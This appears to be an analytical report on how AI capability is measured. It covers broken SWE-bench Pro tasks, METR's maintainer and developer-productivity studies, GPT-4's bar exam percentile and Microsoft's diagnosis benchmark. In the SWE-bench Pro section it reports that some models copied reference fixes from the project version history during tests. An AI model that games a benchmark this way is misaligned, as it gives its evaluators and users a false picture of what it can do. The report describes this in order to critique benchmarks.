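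To prevent unfair rejections, people rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements based on the hidden tests. Where the tests call a function by name, the instructions give the name, which would have prevented the pylint problem. Scale also ran every set of tests three times and dropped the unreliable ones. Pro's tasks are also larger, with the average human repair changing 107 lines in four files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified need only one or two lines changed. At launch, GPT-5 had the best score, 23.3%. The Center for AI Safety later moved its public dashboard from Verified to Pro, as it announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

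In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. Software examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged task and counted 249 broken ones, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

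Some faults were in instructions that people had added. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library, an online book catalogue, where the description called for one space and the hidden test required two. Morph describes a report of a similar fault in Navidrome, a music server. The written requirement is to return an empty value, but the test checks for a value whose identifier is "1". The human-written fix passes because it doesn't follow the requirement. Longer instructions leave the model less to guess, but they also give their writers more chances to contradict the tests.

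Other tasks had tests so lenient that they accepted incomplete repairs. The agents flagged this as the main fault in 4.1% of the public set, and the engineers in 9.4%. Both figures may be too low, because the filter that chose the 286 suspicious tasks relied partly on records of failed attempts, and few attempts fail when the tests accept almost anything.

### How a model can score 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

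OpenAI noted that the best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher score, which matches Mythos 5's in R&D World's table, amounts to about 587 of the 731 tasks, more than either count of sound tasks.

| | AI agents' review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Highest possible score if no broken task can be passed | 72.6% | 65.9% |
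| Highest possible score if only those with lenient tests can be passed | 76.7% | 75.3% |
| Broken tasks that a model scoring 80.3% must have passed | at least 56 | at least 105 |

Lenient tests explain part of this, since they make a broken task easier to pass than a sound one. But at least 26 passes (by the agents' count) or 36 (by the engineers') remain unexplained. Some could be good guesses. If a vague instruction has two reasonable readings, a model will choose the one the tests expect about half the time, and it can do better by studying how the rest of the project's code is written. Memorization probably contributed less than it did on Verified. In February, OpenAI found only a few, milder cases of contamination in Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

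Models could also copy the answer during the test by searching the version history supplied with each project, which included the later human fix. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, removed Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models were doing this. Morph cites a report that Claude Opus 4.6 exploited the history in 21 of 100 tasks on one widely used harness. Neither source gives a figure for Mythos 5, so it isn't clear whether copying contributed to the 80.3%. Such copying is easy to prevent. When Epoch AI runs Verified, it deletes all history after the date of the issue and cuts off the internet.

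Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, also checked Pro's grading. According to Morph, Datacurve found that the tests accepted incorrect code 8.5% of the time and rejected correct code 24% of the time. If the tests rejected 24% of all correct repairs, even a perfect model would score only 76%. The rate may have been right for the models Datacurve examined, but it must be lower for a model that scores 80%.

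Better models account for only part of the 57-point rise. GPT-5 scored 23.3% at launch and has 41.8% on the current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. Scale now gives most models 250 turns and no cost limit, but it ran others with 50 turns and a cost cap. The newer GPT-5 entry also used a high reasoning setting, which may have helped.

The best score on Scale's leaderboard, 61.5% by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, is below both ceilings, so only scores that developers measured themselves contradict the idea that the broken tasks are impossible. But Scale's list does not include the strongest recent models. Morph reports a score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. If that score is for the public tasks, the model passed at least 126 of the 200 tasks that the agents considered broken, or 175 of the engineers' 249. Models can therefore often pass broken tasks, but they may do so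 through guesswork, memory or a lenient test instead of a correct repair.

OpenAI had something to gain from the withdrawal. In R&D World's table, its GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on Pro, while Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the coding index and overtook Claude Opus 4.8, at 73. Artificial Analysis had measured GPT-5.5 at 31% on Pro, little more than half the score OpenAI reported, which shows how much the score depends on the harness. Still, the tasks are public, so anyone can check, for example, whether a description asks for one space while the test expects two.

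Scale released a second version in September, with 642 validated tasks in place of the 731. According to Morph, the human repairs pass the tests on all 642. This confirms that the software around the tests works, but not that the tests are fair to other solutions. The human repair also passed pylint's tests, because it contained the function they required.

### What maintainers would merge

Tests can also be too lenient. In March 2026, METR published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written repairs from Verified. Two maintainers worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one on pytest (a testing tool). The repairs came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. Of the 296 repairs, 265 had passed the hidden tests. Without knowing who had written each repair, the maintainers decided whether to merge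 it or ask for changes, as they would in their normal work.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human repairs that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68%. Some rejections were a matter of taste, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the repairs as at least 80% of the way to acceptable. METR used 68% as the standard a model could be expected to reach and divided the models' merge rates by it.

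Suppose a model passes the hidden tests on 60% of the tasks, and maintainers would merge its repairs on 24%. The raw gap is 36 points. Dividing 24% by 0.68 gives 35%, which reduces the gap to 25 points. The real gaps averaged 34.9 points raw and 24.2 points adjusted.

METR's margin of error, about five points either way, leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which is based on only 47 repairs. The true acceptance rate for human repairs could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 80%. In the example, the adjusted gap would then be between 16 and 30 points, so there is clearly a gap, though its size is uncertain.

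The maintainers rejected repairs for three main reasons: the code did not fix the fault, it broke something else, or it was badly written by the project's standards. Only the first two mean that the tests passed faulty code. The tests were never meant to check style, so the 24 points overstate how often they gave false positives. But poor style still matters to a reader who takes a score of 60% to mean that a model can close 60% of a project's issues without help, because the maintainers won't merge badly written code.

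The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing repairs did not fix the fault. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Claude models.

METR does not conclude that the models could not write code that maintainers would accept. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually gets comments from a maintainer and revises the work. METR expects that better prompts would solve many of the style problems. The models are also old by now. The newest was Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the runs predate an upgrade of Epoch AI's harness that raised scores significantly. Nobody has repeated the review with a model that passes 95% of the tests.

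Some of the conditions were unrealistic. The maintainers lacked the automatic checks that their projects normally run on new code, which made their job harder. METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests and removed leftover debugging files from the repairs, which helped the models. The tasks were also small, with human repairs averaging about 17 lines.

METR also expressed the gap in terms of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that it completes half the time. Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when graded by the hidden tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both numbers are rough, because few tasks in Verified take longer than an hour and the estimates rely on extrapolation. The study offers only weak evidence that the gap was growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores,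 but the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, among models that were the best of their time.

METR thinks the gap makes an earlier result of its own, that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, slightly less surprising.

### One wrong rejection in 27

For its main figures, METR assumed that every repair the hidden tests rejected was invalid. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 rejected repairs for 27 issues and found a valid repair for only one issue (3.7%). This seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that 82 of the 138 tasks it audited were seriously flawed.

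The two results are consistent after accounting for how strong the models were and what the maintainers had to decide. If the tests for the 82 flawed tasks reject every correct repair, a model that writes working code for half the tasks in each group would pass 209 of the 418 sound tasks and fail the other 209. It would also fail all 82 flawed tasks, although 41 of its repairs work. Of its 291 failures, 41, or 14%, would be wrong rejections.

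METR, however, counted a test's rejection of code as wrong only if a maintainer would have merged that code. Maintainers merged between a third and a half of the AI repairs that passed the tests. If they were equally strict with working repairs that failed the tests, they would have merged about 5–7% of all the failures. That would be between one and two out of 27, and METR found one.

A stronger model that writes working code for 95% of the tasks would fail only about 21 of the sound ones, but the flawed tests would still reject about 78 of its working repairs. The flawed tests would therefore cause about three quarters of its failures. METR's assumption was reasonable for the models it studied, but it would be a poor one for the models of late 2026, unless they can guess or have memorized what the flawed tests require.

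METR's check was too small to be conclusive on its own. One case in 27 is consistent with a true rate as high as 19%. The repairs came from a pilot and a later check, not a random sample, and the three projects did not include pylint, SymPy or Django, which supplied OpenAI's examples.

### Coding tests at the end of 2026

Developers have not agreed on a replacement. OpenAI has stopped recommending either benchmark and has called for new ones that experienced programmers write specifically to test models. In February it pointed to its own GDPval as an example to follow. Professionals write the GDPval tasks in private, and trained reviewers grade the results. This avoids leaked answers and overly literal tests but costs much more.

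Anthropic still reports Pro scores. LLM Reference lists 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.1, averaged over five runs, and notes that Anthropic doesn't say which harness or which part of the benchmark it used. Without those details, the score is hard to compare with anyone else's. Morph reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai published neither Verified nor Pro scores for its model GLM-5.3, and gave results for Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE and a test of its own.

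Terminal-Bench has also become harder. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on version 2.1 in June. Claude Opus 5 took the lead on version 3.0 that summer with 43.5%, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The SWE-bench team has expanded beyond single issues. Its website lists CodeClash, released in November 2025, which gives models a goal instead of a fixed task, and ProgramBench, released in May 2026, which requires them to build whole programs from scratch.

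## METR's developer study: who was tested, on what work, and when

SWE-bench tests a model working alone, but many programmers use AI as an assistant. In July 2025 METR published a trial in which experienced programmers did their normal work, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

The trial was careful, and its result was probably right for the people and tools involved, but many readers took it as a finding about AI coding tools in general. When METR tried to update the figure, so many programmers objected to working without AI that METR considered the new data unreliable.

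### Sixteen programmers and a coin flip

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the project had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet.

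Earlier studies had often counted lines of code or pull requests, but a programmer with AI can produce more of both without getting more done. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, later looked at ten of the developers in this trial and estimated that they wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. METR avoided the problem by fixing the list of tasks before the coin flip and measuring time:

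change in time = (time with AI allowed / time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer on average, but they were also slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. After correcting for this, Becker and colleagues estimated that allowing AI increased completion time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

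The developers timed themselves, but their times were close to those in the screen recordings. For the same tasks, the recordings showed a 25% slowdown and the developers' own times showed 24%. Some code had not finished review when the trial ended, but even extreme assumptions about the missing review times moved the estimate only to between 14% and 23%. However, the confidence interval for the slowdown nearly reaches zero, and it becomes somewhat wider when the analysis also allows for chance in which developers were chosen. The trial is strong evidence that AI did not save these developers the time they expected, but weaker evidence of how much it slowed them down.

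### Feeling faster

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%. All four figures are far outside the interval, so the evidence that people overestimated the time savings is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed the developers down.

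The recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output, checking it and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the code and doing the work by hand.

Some developers said working with AI took less effort, and easier work may feel like faster work. Developers also do each task only once, so they have nothing to compare it with. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, which suggests they valued something about it besides speed.

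The developers expected too much from AI overall, but they could tell which tasks suited it better. On the tasks where they expected to save the most time, AI did not slow them down.

### Why the result did not cover programmers in general

A maintainer with five years on a project knows where everything is, which odd lines of code must stay, and other unwritten rules that an AI model lacks. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with the code and the size of the projects. Developers slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew best. AI could help with unfamiliar work. One developer who was new to Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a change, thought the task would have taken three hours longer without AI.

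Such comparisons within a small trial are only suggestive. For example, only one developer was at first known to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and that developer appeared to be about 25% faster with AI. A second developer then reported having had over 100 hours before the trial began. AI had slowed this second developer down, and including that developer's tasks would have reduced the experienced group's speed-up to roughly zero.

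Other experiments had tested much simpler work. In one, programmers finished a very basic web server 56% faster with AI. They had no existing code to understand, and the model had probably seen many examples of such servers in training. Both results can be correct, since AI may help a great deal with a new, simple program and slow an expert down on a large, old one.

Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before Claude Opus 4 was available. Becker and colleagues warned that the trial did not show that AI fails to speed up most developers, or that future models would fail to speed up these developers on the same projects.

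### How METR chose its headline

METR expected people to misread the result. In its account of its communication strategy, METR describes choosing between two titles for the main chart. One would have emphasised that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up, which METR considered the more robust finding and the more likely to hold elsewhere. The other stated that AI slowed developers down.

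METR chose to emphasize the slowdown. Many of its researchers believed that AI was already capable and improving quickly, and if they were wrong, playing down a result that conflicted with that belief would have misled people. METR also expected many people to see the chart without reading the paper, so it tried to fit the developers' experience, the size of the projects and the number of tasks into the title and subtitle.

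That choice is hard to fault, because the trial measured the slowdown, but some coverage left out the qualifications. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one specific setting. Fortune presented it as a challenge to the idea that AI makes workplaces more efficient. The paper's title contains the words "Early-2025 AI", yet in July 2026 the headline of Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026) still said that AI coding lowers developers' efficiency by 19%. That headline is out of date, and its arithmetic is slightly wrong, because someone who takes 19% longer over each task gets about 16% less done per hour (1/1.19 = 0.84).

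### The follow-up and its minus signs

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
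| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative number here means that tasks took less time with AI, although METR (2026) calls the figure for the returning developers a "speedup of -18%", which would normally mean a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the original group's estimate as "essentially unchanged". The estimate went from 19% more time with AI to 18% less, so that description would be fair only if the second figure were also a slowdown.

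*METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, also corrects a misreading in the other direction, that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. Claims of this boost correctly reported an estimated speedup, but they left out the other 47 developers, the interval that includes zero and METR's view that the data were unreliable.

For the returning developers, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 minutes with AI in the first trial and 82 in the second. Chance would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time if the trials were otherwise alike, but only ten of the original 16 developers took part in the second, METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and the developers had become choosier about which tasks they submitted.

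### Tasks and people missing from the trial

By late 2025, many developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, and some stayed out of the trial for that reason. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR they were not submitting some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

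To see how this affects the estimate, suppose ten developers have ten tasks each, and every task takes two hours without AI. Three are enthusiasts, and AI halves their time on every task. For each of the other seven, AI halves the time on four tasks and makes no difference on the other six.

| Work included in the trial | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten developers, all tasks | 200 | 142 | −29% |
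| Seven developers, all tasks | 140 | 112 | −20% |
| Seven developers, half of the AI-suited tasks held back | 112 | 98 | −12.5% |
| Seven developers, all of the AI-suited tasks held back | 84 | 84 | 0% |

AI is equally useful in every row, but the measured benefit shrinks from 29% to zero. Assigning tasks at random does not prevent this, because it only applies to the tasks that developers submit.

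Unfinished tasks can have the same effect. Some developers were less likely to complete a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If developers give up on the longest tasks they have to do by hand, the ones they finish look quick, and AI looks worse by comparison. Timing tasks had also become harder, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

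METR concluded that its estimates probably understate the benefit of AI. That seems likely, but the example works only if the developers who stay out of the study are right about how much AI helps them. The developers in the first trial were wrong about that, and most of them kept using Cursor anyway, so refusing to work without AI doesn't prove that it speeds a developer up a lot.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the second trial's data to estimate a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a substantial saving. If developers held back such tasks, the trial would therefore miss some of the benefit. The estimate for the developer who gained the most was 25%, though the highest of many noisy estimates may be partly due to luck. The data don't show how AI would have done on the tasks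 that developers never submitted, which may have been the ones it suited best.

### Asking people instead

Surveys avoid these problems, since nobody has to give up AI to answer one. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

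The two questions can have very different answers. Suppose someone spends a tenth of the week making a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI speeds up nothing else. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks. The person could then honestly answer "3.9 times as fast", even if the website has little value.

People may also misjudge their speed, as the developers in the first trial did in 2025. They thought AI had cut their time to 80% of what it would have been without it, but the measured figure was 119%, about 1.5 times as much. If the survey's respondents were wrong by the same factor, a reported threefold speed-up would be about twofold. There is no particular reason to expect the same error with newer tools and different people, but an error of that size would not turn the typical answer into a slowdown.

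METR had other reasons for caution. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more willing to take part.

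Kwa tried to use the amount of code people produce to estimate the benefit of AI. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In Kwa's simplest model, research output rises by M^β, where M is the growth in code and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend on coding. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, output rises 2.8 times. But Kwa's rough central estimate from the 2025 trial is that AI writes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job. Adjusting for this lowers M to about 4.4 and the gain to 2.1 times. Lines of code are again a weak measure, and Kwa also suspects that researchers now write a lot of code that is barely useful.

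### Comparing one model with another

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR's latest experiment, gets around the reluctance to work without AI by giving everyone an AI model. In this pilot study from November, participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

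Since everyone had the same task, nobody could hold back tasks that suited AI. But the pilot can't show how either group would have done without AI, and a single optimisation problem with a clear measure of success is not typical of software work.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), a study of everyday work, points the other way. It followed developers who switched to newer models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and measured outcomes such as the number of pull requests they merged each week. Pull requests can be large or small, a weakness in this measure that METR had avoided in 2025. The comparison group for three of the upgrades also had only 17 to 27 developers.

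Studies of AI assistance often reach different results partly because they measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes across the research, while a typical study used five. They concluded that AI assistants can help, but the evidence does not support a simple answer for every setting.

Faster coding may not produce an equal increase in finished software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records from 718 firms and found that AI assistants and agents both made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise as much. With agents, the delay moved to code review, where colleagues took longer, left more comments and asked for revisions more often.

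## GPT-4's bar exam and AI diagnosis: unequal human comparisons

METR's trials compared programmers who could use AI with programmers who could not. Many other studies compare the AI itself with people, so their results depend on who the people are and what help they have. In two well-known examples, from law and medicine, the AI's score has held up fairly well, but the choice of people, or the rules they worked under, made its lead look larger than it was.

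### Where the 90th percentile came from

In March 2023 OpenAI launched GPT-4, then its leading model, and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam, the test that American law graduates normally take before they can practise. In its technical report, OpenAI put the score "around the top 10% of test-takers" (Tech Brew, 2024), or at about the 90th percentile. OpenAI described its percentiles as conservative.

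The test was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many states use. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written work (six essays and two practical tasks). Most of these states set the pass mark at 270. GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of the percentile. The exam's organisers do not publish percentiles, and OpenAI's report cites no source for this one. His best lead was a footnote in an early draft by Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, who had run the simulated exam. It mentions a chart from "a recent exam administration" that puts GPT-4 close to the 90th percentile. A chart for the February 2019 Illinois bar exam fits that description, because it places a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

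The bar exam is held in July and February, and most February candidates have already failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were retaking the exam. Retakers score much lower than first-time candidates. On the Illinois charts, the median score was about 264 in February, which is below the usual pass mark, and about 282 in July.

### One score, four percentiles

Martínez worked out where GPT-4's score would fall in other groups.

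| Compared with | Whole exam (298) | Multiple choice (158) | Written half (140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are easiest to understand with a group of 100 first-time candidates. About 62 of them would score below 298, and 31 of those 62 would score below 270 and fail. Leaving out the failures leaves 69 people who passed, 31 of whom scored lower than GPT-4, and 31/69 is 45%. (The abstract of the paper gives the 48th percentile, which is the value in its tables for a score of 300.)

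The same calculation applies to the written half. About 42 of the 100 would score below 140, and 31 of those would score below 135, which is half the pass mark. Removing the 31 leaves 69 people, 11 of whom score below 140, which is close to the 15th percentile in the table. But some people pass with a written score below 135 because they do well on the multiple-choice questions. Martínez knows this and expects the errors in the two halves to balance out. Still, adding these people back would raise GPT-4's percentile on the written half, so the 15th is probably a little too low.

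The figures for first-time candidates are estimates. Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve, took the average from official data and inferred the spread from New York's pass rate. The July figure, which is about 20 points below OpenAI's, doesn't depend on these assumptions because it comes from a published Illinois chart.

The right comparison group depends on the claim. OpenAI wrote of "test-takers", and pooling the February and July candidates would give a percentile between the 68th and the 90th. Martínez prefers first-time candidates or, for a comparison with lawyers, people who passed, according to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*. He also mentions that candidates gain almost nothing by scoring well above the pass mark, so many of them have little reason to aim higher. GPT-4's rank at the 45th percentile of those who passed therefore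 does not show that it knew less law than the average new lawyer.

### Marking the essays

Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half and got almost the same result, 75.6% correct against 75.7% in the original. The written score is less certain because the original researchers marked it themselves and did not follow the official procedure.

In a real bar exam, trained graders follow detailed guidelines for each question. They first mark the same 30 anonymous essays to check that they apply the same standard. Katz and colleagues were lawyers but reported no training in marking bar exams. They compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" published by the state of Maryland. Maryland's examiners describe these answers as neither average nor necessarily perfect. Nobody outside the state's examining board knows what scores they received, so a similar answer is hard to score.

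The researchers did send samples to independent lawyers, who did not know who had written the answers and gave them scores at least as high as the researchers had. This makes deliberate or unconscious favouritism less likely, but the lawyers also had no official grading guidelines.

If the graders marked GPT-4's written answers nine points too high, its correct percentile among first-time candidates would be the 24th rather than the 42nd on the written half, and about the 52nd rather than the 62nd overall. It would still have passed. Because it scored 158 on the multiple-choice half, it needed only 112 on the written half, 28 points less than the graders gave it. About 96% of first-time candidates score above 112 on that half.

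The prompt also affected the percentile. When Martínez simply asked GPT-4 to answer each question, it got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right. With worked examples and clear instructions about the format, it got 79.5%. Among first-time candidates, those scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles for the multiple-choice half of the exam.

Katz and colleagues rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Their main claim, that GPT-4 passed, is not really in dispute. GPT-4 also still improves on its predecessor when both are compared with first-time candidates, since GPT-3.5 was at only about the 2nd percentile of that group. But the evidence does not support the claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10%, or any suggestion that it wrote legal essays better than most lawyers.

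Passing the exam is also weak evidence that a model can do a lawyer's job. The questions cover general principles, not the law of any one state, and lawyers' work doesn't consist of answering multiple-choice questions. Human candidates sit the exam without books, while GPT-4 was trained on a huge amount of text, which Martínez argues effectively made the exam open-book for the model. Microsoft's first study of AI diagnosis had a similar imbalance, and a later one measured its effect.

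### Diagnosing a patient by asking questions

Earlier tests of medical AI often gave a model a complete description of a patient and several possible diagnoses to choose from. Doctors rarely get either; they begin with a complaint and must decide what to ask and which tests to order.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes a benchmark built to test those decisions. Microsoft researchers took 304 difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital, published in detail in the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM), and turned each into an interactive exercise. In a made-up example, the exercise opens with a sentence about a woman who has had a fever and a swollen neck for two weeks. The doctor or AI could ask whether she had travelled recently, order a blood count and a biopsy, and then commit to a diagnosis.

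A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case and reveals only what the doctor or AI asks for. In *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain that the gatekeeper makes up a realistic result if someone orders a test that the published case does not include, because replying that no result was available could hint that the test was not important. A second model scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a scale from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. The benchmark also adds up the cost of the tests, so that a system cannot look good by ordering all of them.

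Microsoft's own entry, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), is software that makes existing language models act as what Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* calls a virtual panel of physicians. The simulated doctors propose diagnoses, debate them, check each other's reasoning and weigh each test's likely value against its price.

### Twenty-one doctors without a textbook

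MAI-DxO diagnosed about 85% of the cases correctly in the June 2025 study. A group of 21 American and British physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, diagnosed 19.9% correctly. Mikhail (2025) reported in *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases* that the AI was four times as accurate as doctors.

The physicians were all generalists, and The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that they could not use search engines, textbooks or AI, consult colleagues, or refer patients to a specialist. A generalist who meets a baffling case in a hospital would normally do at least one of these things. The cases were also among the hardest that a leading journal had published, and many fell outside a generalist's usual work. The 19.9% figure is therefore a poor measure of how often patients with such illnesses get the right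 diagnosis in practice.

A reasonable argument for banning searches is that NEJM publishes the answers along with the cases, so a physician who typed in a few symptoms might find the case being tested. But a ban on textbooks limits only the physicians, because a language model has certainly been trained on a great deal of medical literature, possibly including the older cases.

The AI also had a simulated panel, while each physician worked alone, but this explains only a small part of the 65-point gap in accuracy between MAI-DxO and the physicians. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* reports that the panel raised the accuracy of ordinary models by an average of 11 percentage points.

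### The same cases with textbooks and web search

The journal Science published a new version of the study on 22 October 2026, and Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced it the same day. For this version, Microsoft also tested physicians who could use textbooks and search the web, and added more typical cases from American emergency admissions. The last three rows of the table show the results, as given in a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*.

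| Cases and conditions | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM, no references (2025) | 85% | 20% | 65 points | 4.3 |
| NEJM, no references (2026) | 83% | 22% | 61 points | 3.8 |
| NEJM, textbooks and web search (2026) | 83% | 36% | 47 points | 2.3 |
| Emergency admissions (2026) | 80% | 47% | 33 points | 1.7 |

MAI-DxO did about equally well in both years, so nearly all of the change came from the physicians' scores. Access to references raised their accuracy by 14 points, which closed a little under a quarter of the gap. Lacking textbooks therefore handicapped the physicians, but it was not the main reason they did so much worse. If any of them found a published case online, the 36% would be too high and the remaining gap too small.

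News reports of the same study used different baselines. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) called the tool more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, which matches the comparison with physicians who had references. The Korean report's subheading gave a figure of up to 3.7 times, which matches the comparison with those who had none. Both figures are correct, but the first comparison is closer to how doctors work.

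Ratios of this kind also depend on how hard the cases are. On the emergency cases, the physicians were wrong 53% of the time and MAI-DxO 20%. A writer could report that the physicians were wrong 2.7 times as often or that MAI-DxO was right 1.7 times as often, but the gap of 33 percentage points is harder to misread.

The emergency cases were also more like the illnesses generalists see every day, and the physicians did better on them, so the smaller gap does not mean that this comparison was fairer. That similarity makes the 33-point gap more relevant to ordinary hospital work than anything measured on the NEJM cases.

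A study of emergency diagnosis found a smaller lead for AI. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The researchers gave the model patients' histories, which made the task different from Microsoft's, so the choice of physicians alone can't explain why the AI's lead was 12 points in this study and 33 in Microsoft's.

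### Specialists and teams

박 also reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch. The physicians in Microsoft's study were internists and general practitioners, but in a hospital, specialists or teams of doctors handle cases this difficult. The objection would apply even if the generalists could use a search engine.

If five physicians each had an independent 36% chance of diagnosing a case, at least one of them would get it right 89% of the time (1 − 0.64^5), more often than MAI-DxO. A real team of generalists would do worse, because physicians tend to miss the same cases and the team would still have to recognise the correct suggestion. But a specialist in the right field might do far better than 36% alone. The published figures don't show whether MAI-DxO would beat the people who normally diagnose these patients.

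A generalist's score is still useful for some decisions. In a small clinic with no specialists nearby, the realistic alternative to the AI may be one generalist with a textbook and an internet connection. For that clinic, 83% against 36% is close to the right comparison, but only for patients who resemble the test cases, and most will not. A large teaching hospital would want to compare the AI with its own referral system and to know how well its doctors do when they use the AI.

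### What a simulated case leaves out

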